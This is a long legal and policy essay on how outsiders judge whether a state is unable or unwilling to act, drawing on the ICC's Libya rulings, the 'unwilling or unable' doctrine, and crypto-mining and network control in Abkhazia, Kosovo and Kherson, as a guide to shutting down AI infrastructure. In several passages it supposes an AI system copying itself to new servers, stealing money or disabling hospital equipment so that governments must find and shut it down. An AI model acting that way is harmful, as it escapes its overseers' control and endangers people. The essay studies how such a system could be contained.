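Somalia's government told the Security Council that it could not police its own waters, and nobody disagreed. It is harder to establish that a state is unable to act when its government insists that it can and others doubt it, or when a foreign state declares it unable without consulting it. In 2013, judges in The Hague heard evidence from both sides before deciding whether Libya could try two members of its former regime. In 2014, the United States decided for itself that Syria was "unwilling or unable" to stop an armed group, and bombed the group there without Syria's consent.

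The two cases are useful here mainly as examples of how outsiders judged a state's ability to act, and on what evidence. Neither case involved computers, and holding a trial requires far more of a state than switching off a server.

### What Article 17 asks

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and crimes against humanity. It acts only where national courts do not, a principle known as complementarity. Article 17 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires the ICC to leave a case to any state with jurisdiction that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely.

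A state is unwilling if it holds proceedings to shield the suspect, or if it delays them or runs them with bias in a way that is inconsistent with an intent to bring him to justice. To decide whether a state is unable, the judges ask whether its national judicial system has totally or substantially collapsed or is "unavailable", and whether, as a result, the state cannot obtain the accused or the necessary evidence or otherwise carry out its proceedings. Unavailability is the important test for a country whose courts are open but cannot reach a particular suspect.

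Libya never joined the Rome Statute. The ICC still had jurisdiction because the Security Council referred the situation there to it in February 2011 (Kaifala, 2013, *The ICC Rejection of Libya's Admissibility Claim Undermines Complementarity*). The court issued arrest warrants for Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the ruler Muammar Gaddafi, and Abdullah al-Senussi, the regime's intelligence chief. After the regime fell, the new government wanted to try both men at home and asked the ICC to give up the cases.

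### The evidence about Libya

The parties in the Gaddafi case first argued about who had to prove what (International Criminal Court, 2013). Libya accepted that it had to show it was investigating Gaddafi. But it argued that anyone who claimed the investigation was not genuine should have to prove that, to a very high standard, because states should be presumed to act in good faith. The prosecutor replied that a state has the best access to the relevant information, and often the only access. The judges placed the whole burden of proof on Libya, so gaps in the evidence counted against it.

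Libya said it had interviewed about fifty witnesses, including people from the highest levels of the old regime. Libyan law kept investigation files confidential, which limited what the government could send to The Hague. It therefore invited the judges to send somebody to Tripoli to read the whole file, or to give it six weeks to copy the material. Gaddafi's defence lawyers called the offer disingenuous and said Libya was stalling.

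Most of the evidence on the other side concerned things the government did not control. The Zintan Brigade, a militia, held Gaddafi, and the government had not managed to get him transferred. Two witnesses were in detention facilities outside government control, so investigators could not interview them. Gaddafi had no lawyer for the Libyan proceedings. Lawyers for the victims pointed out that there was no special witness protection programme. The defence also accused Libyan officials of giving the court misleading and contradictory information.

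The prosecutor at first doubted that Libya could hold a trial, mainly because Gaddafi had no defence lawyer. She later concluded that it appeared able to, given how much it had done in a short time and in very difficult conditions. The judges rejected Libya's challenge on 31 May 2013. According to REDRESS's *Justice for victims in Libya should not be delayed after ICC decision*, they found that Libya had not provided enough evidence that it was investigating the same conduct as the ICC, and that it was unable to carry out the proceedings genuinely. Either reason would have been enough. On inability, the judges relied on the government's failure to obtain Gaddafi from the militia, its difficulty in securing testimony and the lack of a defence lawyer. They credited Libya with "significant efforts" to rebuild its institutions, and did not find that its courts had collapsed.

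### Why the same state received two answers

Less than five months later, on 11 October, the same chamber found Libya "willing and able genuinely" to deal with al-Senussi, according to the International Criminal Court's *ICC Pre-Trial Chamber I decides that the Al-Senussi case is to proceed* (2013). Libya's courts and security problems were much the same as in May, but the government held al-Senussi in Tripoli after Mauritania extradited him. He too lacked a lawyer, but the judges were not persuaded that this would prevent the trial of a prisoner in government custody.

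Custody was probably the main difference, but the evidence also differed. Garden Court Chambers' *International Criminal Court* (2013) notes that Libya gave the judges enough evidence that it was investigating the same charges against al-Senussi, which it had not done for Gaddafi. Appeals judges upheld both rulings in 2014, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Al-Senussi admissibility ruling sparks mixed reaction from civil society*.

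The two answers are consistent because Article 17 concerns a particular case at a particular time. The same approach would suit AI infrastructure. A government may be able to close a data centre in its capital on the day it is asked, but not an identical one in a town that a militia holds, so a list of "unable states" would be wrong about one of the two sites.

The ICC's procedure was fair but slow. Thirteen months passed between Libya's challenge and the Gaddafi decision, and the appeal took almost another year. Even after the ruling, nobody outside Libya could reach Gaddafi, because the ICC has no police and depended on Libya to hand him over. The Daily Star's *The admissibility of Saif Gaddafi case in ICC* reports that a Tripoli court convicted him in July 2015, and that ICC judges held by majority in April 2019 that they could still try him. An expert panel that certified a government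 as unable to shut down an AI system would have the same problem, because someone would still have to reach the machines.

Libya said that it was able to act and had a reason to exaggerate its ability, whereas a state that shelters an AI company would have a reason to exaggerate its weakness. The ICC's rule on the burden of proof does not transfer easily to that case, because documenting fifty interviews is much easier than proving that nothing more was possible.

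### The American claim about Syria

By 2014 the armed group Islamic State held large parts of Syria and Iraq. On 23 September, the United States began air strikes on the group in Syria and sent the UN a letter setting out its legal justification.

1. Islamic State was attacking Iraq from bases in Syria. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".
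2. Iraq had asked the United States for help, and a state may use force to defend another that requests it.
3. The right applies even though the attacker was an armed group and the attack could not be blamed on the Syrian state.
4. Syria was unwilling or unable to prevent the group from using its territory, so nothing short of foreign force in Syria would protect Iraq.
5. The force had to be necessary and proportionate, and its target was the group rather than Syria.

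Only the fourth step is comparable to the ICC's inquiry, and the letter dealt with it very briefly. It asserted that the Syrian government had shown that it could not and would not confront the group effectively. It did not separate the two claims, and the doctrine did not require it to, because either one is enough. No court examined these claims before the bombing. *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* (Tsagourias, 2025) cites letters in which Syria denounced such operations as violations of its sovereignty. It also quotes a 2022 American letter about strikes on militias linked to Iran, which again called the government concerned "unwilling or unable to prevent the use of its territory".

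### Deeks's criteria, applied to servers

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has tried to give the test more content. She drew five criteria from the historical practice of states, and Deeks (2013), in *The Geography of Cyber Conflict*, applied them to computers. In her example, the armed group Hezbollah corrupts the Israeli air force's control system through servers in Turkey, and two jets crash. Before disabling the servers, Israel should do five things:

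- *Prefer consent or cooperation to acting alone.* There may be no time to negotiate during an attack, so Deeks suggests that states agree in advance on what would trigger permission. The United States already has such agreements for boarding ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction.
- *Ask the host to end the threat, and give it adequate time.* Deeks expects governments to insist on an exception where the host is colluding with the attacker or would tip him off. She warns that too broad an exception would tilt the test against sovereignty.
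- *Assess the host's control and capacity in good faith.* For servers this mostly means technical skill, which is hard to judge from outside because governments keep their cyber capabilities secret.
- *Assess the host's plan.* The victim should accept it if a reasonable state would expect it to work, even if the victim would rather act itself.
- *Consider past dealings.* A host that has dealt with earlier threats deserves more trust.

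Servers make the assessment easier in one respect, because the victim state can see almost at once whether the host state's plan has worked. It can therefore usually let the host state try first without much risk. This advantage would be weaker against an AI system with copies elsewhere, because stopping the activity on a server in one country would not prove that the attack was over.

Deeks also considers a case where the host's plan would work but would damage other users, while the victim has a less harmful method. She thinks the victim would have a credible argument that the host was "unable" to act responsibly. This stretches the word a long way, because a government that could stop an AI system only by cutting power to a whole building would count as unable whenever a more skilled state claimed that it could isolate one tenant. Skilled states make mistakes too. When the American military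 took down a Saudi website in 2008, it also disrupted more than 300 other servers, some of them in Texas and Germany.

The criteria would make a decision more careful and easier to criticise afterwards, but the state that wants to act would still be the one deciding.

### Which states accept the doctrine

*The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine* (Blum and Goldberg, 2022) counts at least ten states that openly endorse the doctrine, including the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Turkey. It lists France, Belgium, Iran and South Africa as having followed the doctrine without endorsing it. These counts are not very stable. Russia, for example, relied on the doctrine to attack Chechen rebels in Georgia, then backed away from it in the debates over Syria.

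Mexico, by contrast, told an informal Security Council meeting in 2021 that the doctrine had no basis in Article 51, which had deliberately been kept narrow. Tsagourias describes the doctrine's legal status as unsettled, citing statements by Brazil, China, Sri Lanka and Vietnam. Iran justified attacks on Kurdish groups in Iraq partly by saying that Iraq had been unable to control them, but later condemned American and British strikes on the Houthis as a violation of Yemen's sovereignty. A government's view seems to depend a good deal on whose territory is involved.

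### The stronger state as judge in its own case

Blum and Goldberg report that critics call the doctrine a self-serving invention of a few powerful countries. In practice, a finding of inability is of much use only to a state with the aircraft or hackers to act on it, and that state makes the finding itself. Tsagourias supports a right to strike armed groups abroad but shares part of this worry. He points out that states have not agreed on a definition of "unable" or "unwilling", on criteria, or on a standard of evidence. The International Court of Justice had a similar concern about the right of intervention that Britain claimed in the Corfu Channel case.

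Defenders of the doctrine reply that it follows from the rule of necessity, under which force in self-defence is lawful only if it is necessary. Foreign force is unnecessary where the host can and will stop the attack itself, so on this reading the test restrains a state that already has a right to defend itself. Defenders can add that a state under attack always has to make the first judgement, since Article 51 lets it respond before the Security Council has acted. This is a good answer to the charge that the doctrine is a general licence to intervene, but it does not answer the complaint that the state judging whether force is necessary is the one that wants to use it.

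Blum and Goldberg take the reply further by basing the right to enter on necessity alone. They borrow from English and American private law, under which a person in an emergency may enter a neighbour's land but must pay for any damage. A state that enters the territory of an unable host would likewise owe compensation for harm to anyone or anything other than its legitimate targets, and perhaps for the entry itself. A host that culpably failed to control the threat would lose some or all of its claim to compensation.

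Having to pay should make a powerful state more careful. Somebody would also have to decide afterwards whether the host was unable or unwilling, which the doctrine currently lets everyone avoid. However, both sides would then have a financial reason to lie, because the state that entered would save money by calling the host unwilling and the host would receive money by calling itself unable.

Tsagourias proposes dropping the test. In his view, an armed attack triggers the right of self-defence whoever commits it, so a state may strike a group abroad without first proving anything about the host state. The strike may infringe the host's sovereignty, but he argues that Article 21 of the articles on state responsibility excuses this. He does not analyse necessity, where the host's ability to act would presumably still matter. His position conflicts with the International Court of Justice's view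 that only a state can commit an armed attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter, although several of its judges have disagreed.

### Does an AI system commit an armed attack?

Among these works, Terranova's 2023 student article, *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, applies the doctrine to AI most fully. She predicts that armed groups will use AI as a weapon and that defences will lag behind. The least developed countries would then be unable to stop such attacks from their territory more often than others, and would suffer the most foreign intervention. She mainly proposes removing the word "unable" from the doctrine, so that a victim could use force only in the territory of an unwilling host. She also recommends more AI regulation and investment in defence.

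The proposal would protect states from being bombed because they are too poor to act. But a host could then block a lawful use of force by claiming to be unable to act, unless the victim could disprove the claim while the attack was still going on. If the claim were true, the victim would need the host's consent or a Security Council resolution to use force.

What a government gains by feigning inability therefore depends on the rule.

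| Rule | Host is unable | Host is unwilling | Legal gain from feigning inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 17 | ICC may take the case | ICC may take the case | None |
| "Unwilling or unable", as the United States applies it | Force allowed | Force allowed | None |
| Blum and Goldberg | Force allowed, with compensation | Force allowed, with little or no compensation | Money |
| Terranova | No force | Force allowed | Protection from attack |
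| Due diligence | No breach if it did what it could | Breach | No responsibility for the harm |

A larger difficulty is that every version of the doctrine requires an armed attack. Terranova's examples, on which most states would agree, include cyber operations that kill or seriously injure people or significantly damage property. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is not publicly known to have done any of these, so it probably would not qualify. An AI system that stole money or copied itself to new servers would not qualify either, but one that disabled hospital equipment and killed patients might.

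Even a deadly incident might not count as an armed attack if no human had ordered it. The doctrine deals with "non-state actors", meaning groups of people. Tsagourias treats an armed attack as a factual event regardless of who commits it, which might cover a system acting without instructions, but he does not discuss AI. He also notes that the International Court of Justice once found no armed attack by Iran because Iran had not intended to hit the particular ships. Lawyers would have to decide what intention means for an AI system that damages a hospital while pursuing some other goal, or whether to consider its operator's intention instead. Timing is another obstacle. Many states accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a government may want to shut down a system because of what it could do in several months.

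Blum and Goldberg ask whether a state might bomb a foreign chemical plant that threatened irreversible environmental damage across the border. They present this as an extreme case, and note that international law has so far been reluctant to let non-military threats justify a breach of sovereignty. An AI data centre is often more like the plant than a militia's camp, since its owner may intend no harm.

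For most AI incidents, then, the doctrine would give other states no right to use force. They would still need to know whether the host state was truly unable to act, to decide whether to offer help or apply pressure.

### Signs that separate inability from pretence

States have not agreed on a checklist for deciding whether a state is unable to act. Terranova collects factors that lawyers have suggested for armed groups, such as whether the host state investigates attacks, arrests the attackers and has the resources to deal with them. The signs below adapt this kind of reasoning to AI infrastructure, where nobody has yet tried them.

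A government that wants a system shut down but can't do it has good reason to ask for help, as Somalia did against piracy. A government that is only pretending to be unable has reason not to ask, because the helpers might succeed. Failing to ask is weaker evidence, though, since a government that really is unable may be embarrassed or afraid that foreign teams will stay. Libya, for example, insisted that it could try Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, but judges at the International Criminal Court found that it could not. A government that is pretending can also ask for help that will never arrive, or for equipment that it wants for other purposes. A request therefore deserves more trust if it specifies the site, what should be done there and the date.

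A host's willingness to accept inspectors is also useful evidence, but it can be ambiguous. When Libya offered to open its investigation file, the government called the offer good faith and the defence called it a delaying tactic. A host can also prepare a site before a visit. A host that refuses may be honest, because governments have security reasons for hiding what their networks can do, as Deeks points out. Inspectors should examine whatever is preventing the state from acting. Someone reading the file in Tripoli would have learned a lot about the investigation but very little about whether the militia in Zintan would give up its prisoner.

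The best sign of whether a government is really unable to act is probably whether it takes the simple steps still open to it. Albania could have warned the British ships even though it could not clear the mines. A government that cannot reach a data centre can usually still warn the victims, name the tenant if it knows who it is, and order the operator in writing to disconnect the machines. If it does none of this, its claim to be helpless is hard to believe. However, an inexperienced government may not know that these steps exist, and a dishonest one can issue an order that it knows the operator will ignore. A simple step may also be dangerous, for instance if cutting a cable would provoke the militia at the other end.

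When officials protect the operator, this suggests that the state is unwilling to act. Police may guard the site against inspectors, or an official may warn the company before a raid. Some officials profit from the business, as happened with scam compounds in Myanmar's border zones. But a ministry may want the machines off while a local commander takes money to keep them on. If the ministry cannot dismiss or overrule him, the state is closer to being unable than it looks from abroad. A court's suspension of a shutdown order is not necessarily protection either, because the judge may be applying the law.

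The last sign is what a government does after it receives the help it said it needed. If it then acts, its inability was probably real. Libya interviewed eight more witnesses after filing its challenge, and its progress persuaded the prosecutor, though not the judges. Continued failure is harder to interpret. An honest government can fail again because the help addressed the wrong obstacle, since training investigators does nothing about a militia. A dishonest government can make improvements that please its donors, such as passing laws and sending staff on courses, without shutting down the machines.

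## Abkhazia, northern Kosovo and Kherson: computing and networks outside the recognised government's control

Cryptocurrency mining is the closest past example of power-intensive computing that a government wanted to shut down but could not reach. Mining computers compete to solve mathematical puzzles and earn newly issued coins. They run day and night, so electricity is the main running cost, and operators look for places where it is almost free. Several of those places have been territories where the recognised government could neither bill for electricity nor send inspectors.

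### Abkhazia's electricity and the shared dam

Abkhazia, a strip of Black Sea coast with about 240,000 people, broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s. TRT World's *Bitcoin miners blamed for energy crisis in Abkhazia* notes that only Russia, which keeps troops there, and a few other states recognise it as independent. For all other states, Georgia is the host state of anything built in Abkhazia, and the administration in Sukhumi, the regional capital, is a de facto authority.

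Most of Abkhazia's electricity comes from the Enguri hydropower plant. The dam, the reservoir and part of the tunnel that carries the water are in territory the Georgian government controls, while the power station and the rest of the tunnel are in Abkhazia, according to *Abkhazia, Georgia's Energy Security at Risk*. Under an informal arrangement from the 1990s, Abkhazia gets 40 per cent of the output and the rest of Georgia gets 60 per cent. Abkhazia pays nothing for its share and has often taken more. In 2020 it used 64 per cent, according to BM.GE's *How much electricity does occupied Abkhazia receive for free?* (2021). DFWatch, a Georgian news site, reports a ministry's finding that the Enguri company made a profit of 1 million lari in 2024 and would have made 44 million without supplying Abkhazia.

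Georgia controls the dam, but if it cut off the water to stop the cryptocurrency mines in Abkhazia, it would lose its own 60 per cent of the plant's electricity and cut off homes and hospitals. The Abkhaz side could also retaliate from the turbine hall. The mines might keep running anyway, because Russia can supply electricity. When the plant closed for nearly three months of repairs, Moscow supplied a billion kilowatt-hours free of charge, according to Caucasus Watch's *Energy issue and recent developments in relations between Russia and separatist Abkhazia*. A government that hopes to shut down a site by cutting its power from outside therefore has to know who else could supply it.

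### What the mining bans did to electricity use

The Abkhaz authorities also wanted the cryptocurrency mines switched off, at least officially, and they had police on the spot. Their record shows that this is hard to do even with physical access to the machines.

Under an early ban on cryptocurrency mining in Abkhazia, the utility Chernomorenergo disconnected 15 farms that together used as much electricity as the whole Sukhumi region, according to JAMnews' *Abkhazia bans cryptocurrency mining*. But importing mining machines stayed legal, which the economy minister later blamed for the ban's failure. In September 2020 the authorities lifted the ban and asked miners to register and pay higher tariffs instead. More people bought machines, and by December power lines and transformers were burning out across the territory. A fire at one substation left half of Sukhumi without electricity.

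OC Media's *Abkhazia moves to shut down cryptomining as blackouts escalate* (2021) reports that officers, sometimes special forces, raided cryptocurrency mines that winter, switched off the devices and put paper seals on them, which was all the law allowed. The owners switched the devices back on after the officers left.

Later rules also had gaps. JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"*, written in the winter of 2024–25, reports that criminal liability began only above 300 kilowatts. The interior minister complained that whenever his officers found a farm that large, it turned out to have several owners, each with a share of the load small enough to bring only a fine. Inspectors had a warehouse full of confiscated machines that they could not destroy without a court order. A bill to ban mining completely had stalled after its first reading. A quarrel over whether to exempt small hydropower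 plants ended with one member of parliament shooting another dead, according to eyewitnesses.

Electricity use did fall, though later than the first bans.

| Year | Electricity use (million kWh) | Enforcement and supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2,550 | Authorities lift the ban in September |
| 2021 | 2,956 | Parliament gives new penalties a first reading |
| 2022 | 3,029 | Peak year; the utility begins a four-year metering drive |
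| 2023 | 2,703 | Scheduled power cuts in February |
| 2024 | about 2,490 | Officials find 2,059 machines; near-total outages in December |
| 2025 | 2,478 | Officials close 24 farms and seize over 1,500 machines |

The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from annual reviews of the Georgian market: Lobzhanidze, Shubitidze and Pignatti's *2021 Electricity Market Review* (2022), a review by the ISET Policy Institute (2023), and the institute's *Electricity Market Review* (2024), which covers 2023. The 2025 figure is the Abkhaz cabinet's, from Абхазия-Информ's *Развитие и модернизация энергетического комплекса Абхазии* (2026). The Georgian regulator's total for that year is nearly identical, which makes the figure more credible. The values for 2020 and 2024 were calculated from the 2021 and 2025 figures and the growth rates published with them.

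Electricity use has fallen about 18 per cent from its peak. The Abkhaz energy minister claimed a much larger fall in December 2025, when he put current use at "almost 2.1 billion" kilowatt-hours, according to Caucasian Knot's *The Abkhaz authorities announced the introduction of preferential electricity tariffs* (2025). He attributed the fall to the campaign against illegal connections, but he was either using a different measure or exaggerating.

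It is unclear how much of even the smaller fall was due to the campaign. The head of Georgia's energy regulator, quoted by BM.GE's *Narmania*, links the changes in Abkhaz consumption to better metering and to the profitability of mining, which drops when coin prices do. Prices alone do not explain the pattern, since consumption fell in 2024 even though bitcoin was close to $100,000 at the end of that year. However, a high price does not guarantee a profit, because mining one coin takes far more electricity than it used to. Power cuts may also account for some of the decline.

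*How Much Does It Cost To Import Russian Electricity For Mining* (Taktakishvili, 2021) reports that Georgia's finance ministry attributed all of the 24 per cent growth in Abkhaz electricity consumption in 2020 to mining. The ministry reasoned that consumption in the rest of Georgia fell by about a tenth during the pandemic while coin prices rose. That makes mining the likely main cause, but attributing all of the growth to it is too confident. A senior manager at Chernomorenergo told OC Media that demand from heaters and air conditioners had been growing for years on wires that nobody had replaced.

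In November 2026 Abkhazia's electricity utility estimated that nearly 13,000 mining machines were running every day despite a total ban, according to Кавказский узел's *Власти Абхазии не смогли победить нелегальный майнинг*. Inspectors could no longer find large farms because the equipment had moved into private homes, which they may not enter without a court's permission. One Sukhumi resident told JAMnews that the machine on his balcony drew 3.5 kilowatts. If that is typical, 13,000 machines would use about 400 million kilowatt-hours a year. The head of the utility puts the territory's yearly electricity shortfall at 600 to 700 million kilowatt-hours, according to Interfax's *Абхазия закупила в ноябре в России почти 10 млн кВт.ч электроэнергии*, so the machines could account for more than half of it.

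Raids got rid of the big sites and scattered the small ones. Price and metering were weak controls from the start. A kilowatt-hour cost about half a US cent in 2021, and in 2025 the utility still collected about 54 per cent of what it billed. Meters now cover 65 per cent of subscribers, according to Sputnik Абхазия's *Экономия и модернизация* (2026). A quarter of the electricity that entered the grid in 2025 was not recorded as delivered to customers. Some of that is ordinary loss in old wires, but with so much power unaccounted for, the authorities will struggle to find a server by its consumption.

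Corruption probably mattered as well. The Democracy Research Institute's *Corrupt and occupation aspects of energy crisis in Abkhazia* (2021) asserts that mine owners shared their proceeds with officials and police. The institute is Georgian and its short analysis gives no evidence for this, but Abkhaz miners have said similar things about their officials. Sukhumi's record therefore reflects both inability and unwillingness, and it would be very difficult to tell from abroad how much each contributed.

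### What Georgia could do

Georgia could count the electricity and complain about the cost, but it had no officers in Abkhazia, no access to meters and no way to serve an order on anyone. BM.GE's *How Much Electricity Is Spent On Cryptocurrency Mining In Georgia?* (2022) reports that the country's regulator put cryptocurrency mining outside the occupied territories at 690 million kilowatt-hours for 2021, but said it did not know the figure for the territories themselves. Georgia therefore failed at the second step of a shutdown, finding the machines, before the question of entry came up.

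Georgia does control the mountain district of Mestia, but residents there do not pay for electricity either, and home mining is common. It had been an acute problem since 2021. In June 2026 police seized 212 machines in three days, according to Sputnik საქართველოს *სპეცოპერაცია სვანეთში* (2026). Physical control made the seizures possible, but it did not stop people from plugging in new machines while the power was free.

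### Northern Kosovo after the ban of January 2022

Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008. More than 110 states recognise it, but Serbia, Russia and a few EU members do not, and they regard Kosovo itself as the breakaway territory. In four municipalities in the north, most residents are Serbs who reject the government in Pristina. According to The Journal, an Irish news site, they had not paid for electricity since the war of 1998–99. The government put the yearly cost at about €12 million.

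Free power attracted cryptocurrency miners. Property owners rented out attics, garages and whole houses to them, according to Prishtina Insight. Not every mine ran on unpaid power, however. A miner with 40 graphics cards told Reuters that he made about €2,400 a month and paid €170 a month for electricity (Gadgets 360, 2022).

In the winter of 2021–22 a unit at one of Kosovo's two main power plants failed, import prices rose, and the government began cutting power to consumers. In early January it banned cryptocurrency mining. Police made their first raids that week in Albanian-majority areas, where they took 70 pieces of equipment. They then went north and confiscated 272 machines in a single operation. Borneo Bulletin's *Kosovo seizes hundreds of cryptocurrency mining devices* (2022) reports the interior minister's statement that the operation ended without incident. By 12 January police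 had announced the seizure of nearly 430 devices, according to RFE/RL. Other counts from the same days are hard to compare because some include parts. Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo Intensifies Hunt for Banned Crypto-Mining Machinery* (2022) reports more than 350 items seized over a weekend, and the items taken from one car included graphics cards, processor boards and electrical fuses.

The finance minister said the 272 machines had used between €60,000 and €120,000 worth of electricity a month. Consumers in the north left roughly €1 million worth of electricity unpaid each month, so if both estimates are right, this one operation may have removed 6 to 12 per cent of the unpaid consumption. Two later raids in Zubin Potok, one of the four municipalities, seized another 194 machines, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kosovo seizes nearly 200 crypto mining devices in Serb-majority north*.

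Regular billing began only in 2024, through Elektrosever, a Serbian-owned supplier that Kosovo had licensed under an EU-brokered deal. Having to pay for metered power should have ended the mines' easy profits. It is difficult to establish how many mines closed because of billing, and how many had already closed because of the raids or moved elsewhere, since nobody had measured the mines before.

Northern Kosovo differed from Abkhazia in that the government's police could drive there. Pristina had little authority in the north and could not collect electricity bills, but it could send in a well-armed unit for a day and bring back a lorry-load of machines. Shutting down a server hall takes about that much control. A government too weak to govern a district may still be able to raid it, and outsiders should ask whether it can before they treat a site there as unreachable.

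### Rulers who invite the machines

In some territories, the local rulers do not want to stop mining. *The Other Bitcoin Boom*, a 2024 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how Transnistria, a strip of Moldova that has governed itself with Russian support since the early 1990s, passed a law in 2018 to encourage mining. A state-backed technology park then offered foreign miners electricity at $0.043 per kilowatt-hour. The electricity came from a power station running on Russian gas that nobody really paid for. One company, run by Russian businessmen from an offshore address, advertised about 40 megawatts of capacity, roughly what Abkhazia's 13,000 scattered machines would draw.

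Moldova had the same difficulty as Georgia, but worse, because it bought around 80 per cent of its electricity from that power station when the RUSI commentary appeared. The commentary recommends sanctions, cyber operations and cutting off the cheap energy. It also reports that Russia's security service protects a cryptocurrency mine in a metals plant in occupied Donetsk, but its evidence for this comes from unnamed sources.

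The computing sites in his account are all mines, not AI data centres. Mining machines work independently, tolerate power cuts and need very little bandwidth, so miners could move them to balconies. Training a large AI model takes thousands of accelerators joined by fast cables in one place, so it could not be spread across flats in Sukhumi. Running a trained model is less demanding. A smaller one fits on a few graphics cards like the Kosovo miner's, but machines built only for bitcoin cannot run it at all. The Abkhaz experience is therefore a poor guide to closing a large training site but a fairly good one to finding small copies of a system.

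### How Russia moved the networks of Crimea and Kherson

A host state that cannot reach a building may still be able to disconnect it, because the companies that carry the building's traffic are often in government-held territory. An occupier can prevent this by rerouting the traffic through carriers it controls.

A local internet provider reaches the rest of the world through one or more transit providers, larger companies that carry its traffic. Its routers announce which addresses they serve, and each network that passes the announcement on adds its own identifying number. Researchers collect these announcements at many points around the world, so they can see when a provider in an occupied town changes transit provider, usually to within minutes. They cannot see whether anyone forced it to change.

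Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. By July, the state-controlled company Rostelecom had a new cable in service under the Kerch Strait, and the Crimean company Miranda-Media sold the connection to local providers. Many of them also kept their Ukrainian suppliers for a long time. *The Internet in Crimea* (Fontugne, Ermoshina and Aben, 2020) combines routing data with interviews to trace a slow shift that took about three years. Mobile service changed faster, with Ukrainian operators leaving during 2014 and Russian-backed ones taking over.

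Russian troops captured Kherson, a Ukrainian regional capital, in early March 2022. The region lost almost all internet service on 30 April. Cloudflare, an American company that handles a large share of the world's web traffic, followed one local provider, Khersontelecom, in *Tracking shifts in Internet connectivity in Kherson, Ukraine* (2022). By 1 May, Khersontelecom's traffic was running through the Russian networks Miranda-Media and Rostelecom. It returned to Ukrainian suppliers within the week, then switched back to the Russian route after a second outage on 30 May.

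Much the same happened to other providers. Soldiers came to their offices and demanded the equipment or the staff's cooperation, according to Ukrainian officials. Damage or deliberate disconnection took down the link to Ukraine. Somebody then reconfigured the provider's routers to send traffic south to Crimea. Ukrainian mobile networks also stopped working in the region at the end of May, and shops began selling unbranded SIM cards with Russian numbers. Ukraine recaptured Kherson on 11 November, and its mobile operators were restoring service within days.

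Kherson's internet traffic probably moved to Russian networks much faster than Crimea's because the cable, the company and the method were already in place in Crimea. The Russian side also had a motive to hurry, because traffic on Russian networks is subject to Russian surveillance and blocking.

Rerouting such a town's traffic changes who can disconnect a server there. On 29 April 2022 Kyiv could have asked Ukrainian companies to stop carrying Khersontelecom's traffic. Two days later that decision was Rostelecom's. The provider kept its old addresses, so anyone looking them up in a registry could still find a Ukrainian company and send a disconnection request to people who no longer controlled the router. Within weeks of an occupation, the recognised government may lose the ability to disconnect a site. It would have to act before then, during a war, when cutting a town's internet also stops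 its own citizens from communicating online.

### Who can consent and who can deliver

Georgia could send the Security Council a letter like Somalia's. But, as with a site in Puntland, foreign engineers would also need the cooperation of whoever controls the area, which in Abkhazia means the Abkhaz authorities and the Russian army. A team that entered with only the Abkhaz authorities' permission would probably violate Georgian sovereignty, even if it did exactly what Georgia wanted.

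The rule on consent concerns acts by other states, so part of the problem disappears if no foreigner shuts the equipment down. When Abkhaz inspectors disconnect it themselves after a telephone call from abroad, the foreign government has only passed on information.

Recognition depends on what a state intends, so governments worried that such contact would imply it can state in writing that the contact leaves the territory's status unchanged. The Enguri plant has run on this sort of arrangement for decades. Conciliation Resources, a British peacebuilding organisation, describes how senior officials from both sides met at the site twice a month, with no formal management structure and with the commander of the Russian-led peacekeeping force present. From September 1997 they also attended a coordinating commission facilitated by the UN. These meetings did not amount to Georgian recognition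 of Abkhazia. ICCN's *Electricity Consumption in Abkhazia* (2019) includes the two sides' opposing views on electricity use.

The main legal authority is the International Court of Justice's 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, which South Africa was occupying unlawfully. The court told states to avoid dealings that implied the occupation was lawful. It added that non-recognition should not deprive the inhabitants of the benefits of international cooperation, and that other states could therefore treat acts such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages as valid. Stopping a system that endangers hospitals seems to be permitted under this opinion. Equipping the local security service to do it is more doubtful, because the articles on state responsibility forbid states to help maintain a situation created by a serious breach of the most basic rules, such as the ban on conquest.

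In the same opinion, the court held that "physical control of a territory, and not sovereignty or legitimacy of title" is the basis of a state's liability for acts affecting other states. On this reasoning, a state attacked from a server in occupied Kherson would expect due diligence from Russia. It could hardly blame Ukraine for not entering a building behind Russian lines, though Ukraine would still have to pass on what it knew.

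An occupying power has its own duties under the Hague Regulations of 1907. Article 43 requires it to restore and ensure public order and safety as far as possible, while respecting the laws already in force unless absolutely prevented from doing so. It could close a dangerous site on that basis. Article 53 lets it seize equipment for transmitting news, even from private owners, but it must return the equipment and settle compensation when peace is made. The drafters had telegraphs in mind. A provider's routers easily fit the description, but whether AI servers do is open to argument. Neither article makes the occupier sovereign, so it could not give a third state valid consent on Ukraine's behalf.

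Whether these duties apply to Russia in Abkhazia depends on who governs there in practice. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2021 that Russia had exercised effective control over the territory after the war of August 2008, while Russia maintains that Abkhazia is an independent state. Russia's influence over Abkhazia's electricity is easier to show. One miner told OC Media that there would be no hunt for miners if Abkhazia did not depend on Russian power, because Russia set conditions. Russia ended its preferential prices in October 2025, and Abkhazia could not afford the market rate, according to JAMnews' *Russia provides Abkhazia with additional free electricity for February*. The Abkhaz president then had to travel to Moscow to ask for more free electricity.

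A foreign government with evidence about a server in Sukhumi would therefore do best to send the same warning to Georgia, the Abkhaz authorities and Russia, because a warning sent only to Georgia would not reach anyone with access to the server. Georgia may object to the letter to the Abkhaz authorities, and a clause saying that the letter does not recognise Abkhazia as a state would not entirely satisfy it.

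## Myanmar's border zones: cutting power and internet to scam compounds from outside

Georgia could not cut the power to Abkhazia's cryptocurrency mines without losing much of its own supply. Thailand had more freedom to act against the scam compounds across its border in Myanmar, which had run for years on Thai electricity and internet. It cut off both in February 2025. The compounds switched to generators and satellite dishes, and by the autumn many were larger than before.

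### The compounds and the militias around them

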